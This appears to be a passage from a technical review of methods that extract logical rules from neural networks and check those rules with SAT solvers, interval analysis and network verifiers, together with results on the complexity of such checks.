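The main experiment used networks for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 nodes, and a softmax layer, which turns the results into a probability for each digit. Only the softmax layer had rules that were both short and accurate. The 128-node layer was much harder to describe with rules than the two convolutional layers. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because its nodes have many inputs that have little effect individually but a large effect together.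 The earlier promoter rules lost some of the network's behaviour in the same way, by dropping small weights.

They repeated the extraction for the softmax layer on two more data sets, including Olivetti, a set of photographs of faces.

| Data set | Complexity (β = 0) | Complexity (β = 0.1) | Accuracy (β = 0) | Accuracy (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0.06 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.28 | 0.06 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
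| Olivetti | 0.03 | 0.024 | 100% | 99.9% |

A small penalty made the MNIST rules much simpler and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But each softmax node in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST stands for one of ten classes. If its atom is true for about a tenth of the images, a rule that always predicts false would already be right about 90% of the time. A rule with 98.7% accuracy would make about 87% fewer errors than that.

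These short rules have conditions on the 128 nodes of the previous layer, and no short rule describes those nodes accurately. Substituting rules back to the image therefore fails after a single step. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest combining the last layer's rules with other methods that show which parts of an image affect a hidden node.

The activation function and the training method also affected how well rules could describe the layers. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, allowed simpler rules than networks with ReLU at about the same minimum error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that this is because tanh levels off at both ends, which leaves fewer inputs marginally relevant. A third network's first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, to reproduce the network's input, before the softmax layer was added. Its hidden layers were mostly easier to describe, but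 no M-of-N rule of any complexity was accurate for its softmax layer. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is highly explainable.

In a preliminary test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the last layer of the MNIST network with its most complex M-of-N rules and tried 1,000 adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a network. The original network misclassified all 1,000, while the version with the rules classified 376 correctly. The rules may therefore classify such images better than the network does, but they agree with it on at most 62.4% of them, far below the fidelity figures in the table.

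Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested only M-of-N rules, with one cut point per node and a fixed order of inputs. Another kind of sentence might describe the difficult layer better, so their evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic.

### Extracting rules region by region

A single cut point for a ReLU node discards how strongly the node is on, but another approach keeps the actual value. For a given pattern of active nodes, each active node passes on its weighted sum unchanged and each inactive node passes on zero, so the whole network computes one weighted sum of the inputs. An analyst can divide the possible inputs into regions, one for each pattern, and treat each region separately.

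Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, do this for networks with categorical inputs. In their example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two ReLU nodes:

- n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
- n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The output is "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, and with this domain constraint the nodes simplify to

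- n₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)
- n₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

For a red tomato, both nodes equal medium + big, so their sum is 2 if the tomato is medium or big and 0 if it is small. For a yellow one, both nodes are 0. The network's rule is therefore ripe ↔ red ∧ (medium ∨ big).

The algorithm works forward from the inputs. It gives each node in the first hidden layer a list of rules, each paired with the weighted sum that applies when the rule holds. For a node in a later layer, the algorithm combines the lists from all of that node's input nodes, adds up the corresponding sums, and splits the regions defined by the rules again where the new node switches on or off.

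Combining the lists could be very slow, because six nodes with 100 rules each have 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations. Lal and Mithal avoid this by making every rule mention the features in the same order. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, as with "red" and "red, small", and the longer rule is their conjunction. Sorting the lists brings compatible rules together, and the combined list has at most 600 rules. However, a rule about a later feature alone has to be split into several rules that mention all the earlier ones.

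For ReLU networks with categorical inputs, the full list of rules has 100% fidelity by construction. Lal and Mithal tested the method on four data sets, using networks with only nine hidden nodes. They also made shorter lists by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Data set | Positive training cases | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity where the network was wrong |
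|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The first column counts distinct combinations of feature values. For adult income and contraception, the full list is longer than a list that memorises every positive training case, but it also covers all other possible inputs. Lal and Mithal say the lists can be safely pruned. That is doubtful for anyone auditing the network's mistakes, because the pruned lists reproduced only about half of those mistakes on the nursery and car data.

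### Partition cells and minterms

A network with l ReLU nodes has up to 2ˡ patterns of active and inactive nodes, and so up to 2ˡ regions. Schmitt's *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells* (2024) calls these regions partition cells and studies networks with a single layer of ReLU nodes. In such a network, the weighted sum for a cell is the sum of the contributions of its active nodes, so storing l sets of weights is enough for all the cells. Many cells may also contain no data.

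To turn a weighted sum into logic, Schmitt trains the network on minterms. A minterm is a conjunction that contains every attribute once, either negated or not. For two attributes a and b with values between 0 and 1, the four minterms have the values (1 − a)(1 − b), (1 − a)b, a(1 − b) and ab, which always add up to 1. Within a cell, the network's output is a weighted sum of these values.

Each weight, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, can be approximated by a sum of fractions such as ½, ¼ and ⅛. In Schmitt's example, the approximation is fairly rough:

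| Minterm | Weight | 1 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬a ∧ ¬b | 0.9 | yes | no | no | no |
| ¬a ∧ b | 0.4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| a ∧ ¬b | 0.7 | no | yes | no | yes |
| a ∧ b | 0.8 | no | yes | yes | no |

Each column defines a logical sentence, which is its "yes" minterms joined with ∨. The four sentences are ¬a ∧ ¬b, a, b, and "exactly one of a, b". The output is approximately the value of the first sentence, plus half the value of a, a quarter of the value of b, and an eighth of the value of the last. This is less simple than an ordinary rule because a reader still has to weigh several sentences and compare the total with a threshold.

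Schmitt tested the method on 1,220 banknotes described by four attributes of their images. The network had three ReLU nodes and classified every note correctly. Only four of the eight possible cells contained any notes:

| Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Genuine | Forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | on | 513 | 0 |
| off | off | off | 0 | 609 |
| on | on | on | 95 | 0 |
| off | on | off | 2 | 1 |

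The rule "a note is genuine exactly when node 2 is on" is right for all but one of the notes, so Schmitt concentrated on the weights of node 2. The sentence for the largest fraction, that all four attributes are low, was 78% accurate by itself. Adding the next two sentences raised the accuracy to 84% and then 98%. These two sentences combine 11 and 8 minterms respectively, and Schmitt draws them as trees to make them easier to read.

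In a network with more cells, the same sentence may be useful in several of them. Schmitt (2026) arranges the zeros and ones in a three-dimensional table, with axes for cells, minterms and fractions, in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*. Schmitt then searches for the largest blocks that contain only ones. Each block corresponds to a sentence that applies with the same weight in all the block's cells.

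The test data came from a blood-donation service, and the task was to predict who would donate. Five ReLU nodes allow up to 32 cells, but just five cells covered 305 of the 356 people. Converting the weights to seven binary digits kept the network's accuracy of 74%. Four blocks were enough to cover the five cells, with accuracies between 70% and 72% on the people they applied to. One block had a simple sentence requiring a recent last donation, many donations, a large total amount and a short time since the first donation. Everyone who met its threshold was a donor, but it identified only 9% of the donors in its cells. Two of the other blocks had trees with six and seven branches, which Schmitt found hard to interpret.

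The method also needs one input for every minterm. Four attributes require 16 inputs, but 30 would require over a billion, so the method can't be applied to an ordinary network after training.

### Networks as logical circuits

Networks with several hidden layers and continuous inputs can also be written exactly in logic if the atoms can be inequalities between weighted sums. *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) uses the fact that ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. The larger of two numbers is at least 0 when either number is (a logical OR), and the smaller is at least 0 when both are (a logical AND).

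Take a network that answers "yes" when ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 1 ≥ 0, where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of the inputs. The minus sign turns the larger of 0 and z₂ into the smaller of 0 and −z₂. The condition becomes

(−1 ≥ 0 ∧ −1 − z₂ ≥ 0) ∨ (z₁ − 1 ≥ 0 ∧ z₁ − z₂ − 1 ≥ 0)

The first bracket is always false, so the answer is "yes" exactly when z₁ ≥ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1. Each condition is a linear classifier, which divides the inputs with a single straight boundary. Repeating the procedure for each layer turns any ReLU network of this kind into a circuit of "and" and "or" over linear classifiers.

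Doing this for every possible pattern of active nodes would produce an enormous circuit. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that the circuit needs only the patterns on the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. In one experiment with two-dimensional data, a network with nine hidden layers had 622 patterns, but only six were on the boundary. The network answered "yes" when at least one of six linear classifiers output "yes". On more complicated data, the same design had 144 boundary patterns out of 2,884.

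They also trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. The intermediate parts of the circuits almost always picked out individual digits, even though the training labels didn't distinguish them. One network, trained on 1,000 images, classified all of these correctly but only 78% of the test images. In its circuit, a part that was supposed to exclude fours had memorised the fours in the training data. The network misclassified none of those fours, but it misclassified 45% of the fours in the test data.

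Snyder and Vishwanath trained a second network on 250 of the same images to tell fours from the digits 5–9, and replaced the faulty part with it. The share of misclassified test fours fell to 9%, and overall test accuracy rose to 83%. This is good evidence that they had identified what the part did, because a repair based on a wrong interpretation would probably not have helped. But not all the circuits were so orderly. One used a classifier to add sevens to its "yes" answers, but that classifier also accepted zeros, so the circuit needed another to exclude them. The circuits also differed between training runs, and they chose the published ones from 21 runs partly because those fitted neatly on a page.

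The circuit gives exactly the same answers as the network, but it doesn't show what a particular hidden node does, because its intermediate classifiers aren't the network's nodes and its structure doesn't resemble the network's. The main practical obstacle is finding the boundary patterns. Snyder and Vishwanath searched a grid of inputs, which is feasible in two dimensions but not for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. For MNIST, they had to add a linear layer of four to six nodes at the front of each network and search over that layer's values. An efficient way to find the patterns from the weights alone would remove this restriction, but they didn't have one.

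## Finding contradictions

If every node sentence is exact, the sentences cannot contradict each other. Running the network on any input gives every atom and node a truth value, and by definition exact sentences are all true together under those values. For example, with a and b on and c off, the small network has h1 on, h2 off and o on, and its three sentences all hold.

The argument also covers correct one-way rules, and domain constraints that hold for real inputs. In *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (2020), Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove a formal version of this argument. They turn each connection in a network into a weighted statement of the form "typical Cs are Ds", and show that the network's behaviour fits the whole collection of weighted statements. Their proof requires activation functions that always increase and have values above 0 and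 at most 1, so it covers logistic nodes but not ReLU nodes.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but consistent rules can still be wrong. If an analyst extracts exactly one ↔ sentence for each node, the set is satisfiable even if every sentence is false of the network. One can choose any input, use the sentences to work out which nodes in the first layer are on, and continue layer by layer. The result is a run of some other network. A contradiction can arise only when two statements concern the same node or when the analyst adds facts from elsewhere. Mayer-Eichberger extracts the conditions for "on" and "off" separately, which gives two statements per node to compare.

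### What can cause a contradiction

The most obvious cause of a contradiction is an extraction error. Averaging the weights of h1 gave the rule "if at least two of a, b, c are on, h1 is on". A correct rule for the same node is "if h1 is on, a is on". When a is off and b and c are on, the averaged rule requires h1 to be on and the correct rule requires it to be off.

Rules about a network must hold at every input, so it is useful to check whether they clash at any possible input. No network could satisfy both of these rules when only b and c are on, even though the rules are satisfiable in the ordinary logical sense, since both are true when everything is off.

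The same clash can occur even when both rules are correct. The averaged rule is correct if a logistic h1 counts as true above 0.4, and the other rule is correct if it counts as true above 0.6. An analyst who combines the rules is therefore using the name h1 for two different atoms.

Giving two nodes the same label has a similar effect. Both h1 and h2 respond to b and c, so someone might label both "alarm". The definitions alarm ↔ a ∧ (b ∨ c) and alarm ↔ ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) contradict each other at all six inputs where b or c is on, although each describes its own node exactly. Labels based on human concepts can cause this problem, because most of the single-concept labels that Mu and Andreas found applied to more than one node.

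A missing domain constraint can also make correct rules contradict each other, as with the robots' jacket colours. The analyst should then add the constraint rather than change the sentences. A constraint that is too strong also causes contradictions. For example, "b and c are never both on" contradicts the record of any real case in which they are.

Finally, the rules may conflict with background knowledge. Suppose a is a safety switch, and the specification requires o to stay off whenever a is off. The small network violates this in three of the four cases where a is off. The extracted sentence o ↔ b ∨ c describes the network correctly, so the fault lies in the network or the specification, which makes this the most useful kind of contradiction for an auditor to find.

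Two rules with opposite conclusions don't contradict each other if their shared premise can never hold. With 0/1 inputs, h1 is on only if input a is on, and h2 is on only if a is off, so h1 and h2 can't both be on. "If h1 and h2 are on, o is on" and "if h1 and h2 are on, o is off" are therefore both correct, because no input makes either of them false. The analyst can delete both, but it's worth asking why they were there, since a rule that never applies may be left over from a mistake elsewhere.

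### Searching with a SAT solver

To find the clash between the two rules for h1, the analyst asks for an input that satisfies the premise of the averaged rule while a is off. In the form that SAT solvers use, this is

(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ ¬a

The first three brackets together mean "at least two of a, b, c". Each part joined by ∧ is a clause, and the solver has to make every clause true. The clause ¬a requires a to be off. Then a ∨ b is true only if b is on, and a ∨ c only if c is on. This also satisfies b ∨ c, so the solver returns the input with a off and b and c on. If it had found no solution, the two rules would not conflict on any of the eight inputs.

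On larger problems, these forced steps usually run out before the solver has an answer. It then guesses a value for an atom and continues. When a guess leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies the earlier choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

To check a whole rule set for contradictions, the analyst can pair each rule that turns a node on with each rule that turns the same node off, and check whether any input satisfies both premises. If the premises mention hidden nodes, the analyst can first replace those nodes with conditions on the inputs.

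Once the solver has found a troublesome input, the next step is to find the rules responsible. Take these five rules for the small network:

1. If at least two of a, b, c are on, h1 is on.
2. If h1 is on, a is on.
3. If a is off and b or c is on, h2 is on.
4. If h1 or h2 is on, o is on.
5. h1 and h2 are never both on.

These rules can't all hold when a is off and b and c are on. A minimal conflicting subset is a group of rules that conflict at this input but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. A simple way to find one is to remove the rules one at a time, putting a rule back only if the remaining rules no longer conflict.

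If this procedure tests the rules in order from 5 to 1, it discards rules 5, 4 and 3 and keeps rules 2 and 1. If it tests them from 1 to 5, it keeps rules 1, 3 and 5. These three conflict because rule 1 turns h1 on, rule 3 turns h2 on, and rule 5 forbids both being on together. A contradiction can therefore have several minimal subsets, and the order of the tests determines which one the analyst sees. Rule 4 is in neither subset, so it does not contribute to the contradiction. Rule 1 is in both, so it is the most likely cause.

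The suspicion needed checking, because rules 2 and 5 could both have been wrong instead. Running the network on this input shows that h1 is off, which makes rule 1 false, and that the other four rules are true. Whenever rules about nodes contradict each other at a real input, running the network once on that input will show that at least one of them is false. Minimal subsets are more useful when a run can't settle the question, for instance because the conflict involves a specification or a concept that no node represents.

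### Checking hidden nodes with answer sets

Comparing sentences only with each other can miss errors. Rules of the form "if this node is on, then …" can never contradict each other, however wrong they are, because they are all true when the nodes are off. They have to be compared with the network itself.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré did this for the MONK's problems using answer set programming. In this kind of logic programming, the user writes rules and constraints, and a solver lists the combinations of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets. Their program chooses a value of 0 or 1 for each of the 17 inputs. For every other node, it computes the activation from the weights and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/n. Each combination of input values determines the values of the other nodes, so a larger n doesn't increase the number of answer sets.

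To check a statement such as "typical Cs are Ds", the solver keeps the answer sets in which C has the highest degree and looks for one in which D fails. If it finds none, the statement holds. When n = 1, "typical" means "on" for any node that is on for at least one input.

The first network they tested had three hidden nodes and had learned its task perfectly. The solver confirmed that when the output is at its highest, the robot's jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. It rejected two stronger claims, one that left out the red jacket and one that left out the case of an octagonal head and body. This is a useful control, because the check could have been so weak that it accepted anything. The solver also confirmed a sentence for each hidden node:

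- if node 1 is at its highest, the jacket is red or neither head nor body is round
- if node 2 is at its highest, the jacket is red or neither head nor body is octagonal
- if node 3 is at its highest, the jacket is not red or the head or body is square

All the confirmed statements held for n = 1, 3, 5 and 9, and each check of the output statement took less than ten seconds.

The sentences partly explain the network's answers. Suppose n = 1 and a robot's jacket isn't red. If nodes 1 and 2 are both on, its head and body are neither round nor octagonal, so both are square and the correct answer is yes. But if the head and body are both round, the sentences imply only that node 1 is off, not what the other two nodes do, so nobody could derive the network's answer from them.

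The choice of n affected the result for a second network, which had learned the third MONK's problem from data with some wrong labels. Its only mistakes were wrong "no" answers, so with n = 1 the solver rejected the statement that a typical "no" robot fails the correct formula. With the finer scale of n = 5, the solver accepted the statement even though the network made the same mistakes, because only robots with the very lowest outputs now counted as typical.

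There are only 432 possible robots, so one could get these results by running the network on every robot and looking at the nodes. The logical version is more useful for adding knowledge from another source, a possible use that Giordano and Theseider Dupré mention.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

A SAT solver treats each input as true or false, so its answer can be misleading if the real inputs are continuous. With 0/1 inputs, h1 and h2 are never both on. But both are on when a is 0.5 and b and c are 1. The sum for h1 is then 1.5 + 2 + 2 = 5.5, which exceeds 4, and the sum for h2 is 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, which exceeds 1.

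When b and c are 1, h1 and h2 are both on for every value of a strictly between 0 and 1. The rule "h1 and h2 are never both on" therefore holds only at a = 0 and a = 1, the only values of a that a SAT solver considers. Between them, a rule with the premise h1 ∧ h2 can apply, although it seemed that it never would.

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) introduced a method for continuous values called validity interval analysis. It gives each node an interval, such as 0 to 0.5, that its activation is supposed to lie in. The intervals are consistent if some run of the network keeps every node within its interval. The method narrows the intervals step by step, and if one of them becomes empty, no such run exists.

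The activation function is a curve, which would complicate the calculation. Thrun avoids this by converting each interval for a node's activation into an interval for its weighted sum. Between two neighbouring layers, all the conditions are then linear, and linear programming can find the largest and smallest values that they allow. There are two phases:

- Forward: find the smallest and largest possible weighted sum of each node in the later layer, and narrow its interval accordingly.
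- Backward: find the smallest and largest activation of each node in the earlier layer that is compatible with the intervals in the later one.

The method repeats this for every pair of neighbouring layers. An interval can only shrink or stay the same, and it never loses a value that a valid run could produce.

To prove a rule, the method assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose h1 and h2 are logistic nodes, the output counts as "yes" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.2, and the rule is "if b and c are 1, the answer is yes, whatever a is between 0 and 1". After subtracting the thresholds, the weighted sums are 3a for h1 and 3 − 3a for h2. Both lie between 0 and 3, so both activations lie between 0.50 and 0.95. Carrying these ranges forward to the output guarantees only a total of at least 1.00, but the rule needs a total above 1.2.

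If the total is at most 1.2, neither node can exceed 0.70, because each contributes at least 0.50. Tracing that limit backward shows that h1 stays within it only if a is at most about 0.28, and h2 only if a is at least about 0.72. No value of a satisfies both conditions, so the total must exceed 1.2 and the rule is proven. The actual minimum of the total is about 1.45.

The method can fail to find a contradiction even when the rule is correct because, as Thrun points out, analysing the layers separately makes it overly cautious. It also can't prove that h1 and h2 are never both on for 0/1 inputs, because an interval from 0 to 1 includes 0.5. Here it helps to consider a = 0 and a = 1 separately. When a is 0, h1 turns on only if 2b + 2c exceeds 4, and when a is 1, the same is true of h2. Since b and c are at most 1, h1 is off in the first case and h2 is off in the second.

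### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The arm stood on a table, so some combinations of joint angles would have driven the arm into it. The network had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip.

To find rules, Thrun picked a random combination of angles that no earlier rule covered, and used it as a very narrow rule about a single point. The program then widened the allowed range of each angle in small steps, and checked after each step that it could still prove the rule. One starting point, with angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, led to the rule

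second angle ≤ 90.5° ∧ third angle ≤ 27.3° → safe

The program had removed eight of the ten original limits, and the rule covered 17.1% of all possible combinations. The rules were much narrower near the table.

| Rules extracted | Average coverage per rule | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

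According to the paper's text, 11 rules, on average, cover more than half of the input space. The table contradicts this, since even 100 rules cover only 47.8%.

The table also shows that the rules overlap a lot: the first ten cover 30.2%, but would cover 97.9% if they were all separate. This overlap can't cause a contradiction, because every rule is proven to hold for the network. A "safe" rule and an "unsafe" rule therefore never apply to the same input, and no further check is needed, even with 10,000 rules. However, the proofs cover only the network's predictions. If the network predicts the wrong height for the arm's tip somewhere, following a proven rule can still send the arm into the table.

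El Mekkaoui and colleagues define the completeness of a rule set as the share of examples it covers. Increasing the number of rules from 1,000 to 10,000 raised completeness by less than 23 percentage points. Thrun notes that no finite number of these rules can cover everything, since limits on single angles have the same weakness as cut points. Thrun also suggests that "neural networks are their own best description", and that compact rules may not suit complex networks.

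### Solvers for whole networks

Later programs can decide many questions that interval analysis leaves open. One approach uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines a SAT solver with a procedure for another kind of reasoning, here linear arithmetic. The solver receives the network's equations, the rule's premise, and the negation of the rule's conclusion. Any solution it finds is a counterexample to the rule, and if no solution exists, the rule is correct.

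A ReLU node with weighted sum t and output y becomes a choice between two linear cases:

(t ≥ 0 ∧ y = t) ∨ (t ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0)

The SAT part picks a case for each node, and the arithmetic part checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities have a solution. The solver may end up trying every combination of cases, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. With 300 ReLU nodes, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

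Katz and colleagues reduced this problem with an algorithm called *Reluplex* (2017), which postpones the choice between the two cases for as long as possible. Until then, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, a node's output may be inconsistent with its weighted sum. The algorithm repairs these inconsistencies as it runs, and splits a node into its two cases only when necessary. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that the Marabou verifier began as a new implementation of the same procedure.

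The main test for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU nodes. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition for network verifiers, three programs decided all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

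The best programs in the competition now mainly use a method called branch and bound instead of working like SMT solvers. They calculate bounds on each node's value and split the problem when the bounds don't settle the question. The bounds serve the same purpose as Thrun's intervals, but they are linear functions of earlier values. If h1 and h2 were ReLU nodes with b and c at 1, their values would be 3a and 3 − 3a. Separate intervals only show that their sum is between 0 and 6, whereas adding the two functions shows that it is exactly 3.

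NeuralSAT, which came fourth of 13 programs on the main set of benchmarks, is closer to a SAT solver. It also learns from conflicts. When a combination of active and inactive nodes turns out to be impossible, it records the combination and avoids it from then on.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition grew to 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 questions about networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions on the main benchmarks, or 94%.

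A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each. The transformer benchmark excludes the easy cases, which accounts for some of the difference.

Most of the image questions also cover only inputs close to one picture, for example whether any slight change to its pixels can alter the answer. An extracted rule may cover a large part of the input space, which makes it harder to check. The closest comparison is a benchmark on safety conditions for control systems, where the property has to hold for every possible state. Three programs solved all 12 of those questions, but the networks had at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters. These results give good reason to expect that a verifier could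 check general rules for a small network, but much less reason to expect it for an image classifier.

### When the solver is wrong

Verifiers can have bugs, so one benchmark tests them by turning logical formulas into networks, the reverse of rule extraction. It contains 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 atoms each, half of them satisfiable and half contradictory. Each formula becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The verifier must determine whether any input makes the formula true, and the benchmark's designer knows the correct answer in advance.

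The network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the designer had to exclude values such as 0.5, the value of a that turned on both h1 and h2. Half of each network therefore calculates whether the formula is true, and the other half checks whether the inputs are all 0 or 1. A suitable test for one input x is

x − ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ 0

For x between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is zero at both ends and positive in between, with a maximum of 0.5 in the middle. Adding this condition for a would let a verifier prove that h1 and h2 are never both on.

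Four programs answered all 100 questions correctly. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, lost points for 14 answers. Across all the main benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

A false report of a clash is easy to catch, because the solver has to supply an input and anyone can run the network on it. The only difficult cases are close to a threshold, where rounding can change the answer. The clash between the two rules for h1 is one of these, since the sum for that input equals the threshold. For such cases, the 2026 competition required the input to meet its conditions exactly but allowed the output to miss its conditions by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needed this allowance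 didn't count as evidence against another program's proof.

A false report that no clash exists is much harder to catch. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Those reports may have been correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a competitor could have refuted ACT only by finding a new one. The designers warn that the remaining cases may not expose unreliable programs. Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers, as a longer-term goal, to produce a proof that others can check whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

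## How hard the checks are, and what a finite rule set can express

One input that breaks a rule is enough to show that the rule is false of a network, but a thousand inputs that obey it don't prove it true, because another input could still break it. No known method can quickly prove, for every network, that a correct rule has no counterexample.

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in co-NP if every "no" has such evidence. Checking whether a rule is correct for a network is a co-NP question, because a counterexample is evidence for "no". A question is co-NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every question in co-NP, and co-NP-complete if it is also in co-NP itself. Most researchers expect that no polynomial-time method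 exists for co-NP-complete questions, but nobody has proved this. But these classes describe the worst case, and the best verifiers decide most of the questions in their annual competition.

With continuous inputs, a counterexample might have too many digits to check quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) therefore uses a list of the active ReLU nodes as evidence instead. Once the list is fixed, only linear conditions remain, and linear programming can check those quickly. A fixed number of ReLU nodes limits the number of possible lists, so the search takes polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

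Katz and colleagues had claimed the same result in their work on Reluplex, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof. One part used a small subnetwork that was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1 but also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

### Correctness, consistency and exhaustiveness

Wurm asks whether an extracted rule is correct for a given network, whether a set of rules is consistent, and whether it is exhaustive. A set is consistent if some network can obey all its rules at once, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for every input. These two properties depend only on the rules, not on any particular network.

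The answers depend on the type of rule:

- Interval rules combine conditions on single inputs or outputs, such as "x is between 1 and 2". Wurm calls them propositional.
- Half-space rules combine conditions on weighted sums, such as "x + 2y is at most 3". Wurm calls them oblique.
- M-of-N rules have a premise that at least, at most or exactly M of N conditions hold, where each condition can itself combine half-spaces.
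- Monotonicity rules compare two inputs, as in "if x rises and y stays the same, the output does not fall". Wurm uses them to make sense of vague rules such as "if x is big, the output is big".

To show that checking correctness is hard, Wurm translates 3SAT into it. This is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses with three literals each (atoms or negated atoms) is satisfiable. The translation builds a ReLU network from the formula. Writing clip(t) for t limited to the range from 0 to 1, the network has

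- two nodes for each atom x, clip(2x − 1) for "x is true" and clip(1 − 2x) for "x is false",
- one node for each clause, which adds up the nodes of its literals and clips the total, and
- an output node, ReLU(sum of the clause nodes − (number of clauses − 1)).

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". The earlier formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ ¬a, which has shorter clauses but works the same way, gives a network with four clause nodes. With a off and b and c on, all four nodes are 1 and the output is ReLU(4 − 3) = 1, so the rule fails. Adding the clause ¬b makes the formula unsatisfiable. At least one of the five clause nodes is then 0 at every input, so the output is always 0 and the rule holds. Intermediate inputs don't change this, because an atom at exactly 0.5 counts as neither true nor false. A fast method for checking rules would therefore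 also decide 3SAT.

The rule in this proof is very simple, and the difficulty lies in the network. Wurm puts the difficulty in the rule instead, in a proof for Boolean networks, which have 0/1 inputs, step functions, and weights and biases of −1, 0 or 1. The network can be any of these, even one whose output is always 0, and the rule has a formula F about the input as its premise and an impossible conclusion. The rule is correct exactly when F is unsatisfiable. This proof matters less for extracted rules whose premise is a short conjunction. But even simple rules can be hard to check on ReLU networks, since Sälzer and Lange show that searching for a counterexample is hard even with one hidden layer, one output and simple bounds on the inputs and output.

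For ReLU networks, Wurm proves the following.

| Question | Interval, half-space and M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule correct of this network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Can some network obey all the rules? | co-NP-hard | always yes |
| Do the rules fix every output? | co-NP-hard | always no |

Checking M-of-N rules is in the same complexity class as checking interval rules, because evidence against an M-of-N rule only has to list which of the N conditions hold, and counting them is quick. Writing M-of-N rules as conjunctions, however, can take an enormous number of rules. Checking monotonicity rules for contradictions is trivial because every network with a constant output obeys all of them.

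The hardness proofs for consistency and exhaustiveness are short. For a formula F, the rules "the output is always 0" and "if F is true, the output is 1" are consistent exactly when F is unsatisfiable. With 0/1 inputs, the single rule "if F is false, the output is 0" fixes every output exactly when F is unsatisfiable.

Wurm states in the conclusion that these verification tasks are in co-NP, but the theorems establish this only for correctness. Extending the result to consistency would require knowing how large the smallest network that obeys the rules can be, which Wurm leaves open for M-of-N rules. The consistency problem may belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder than both NP and co-NP.

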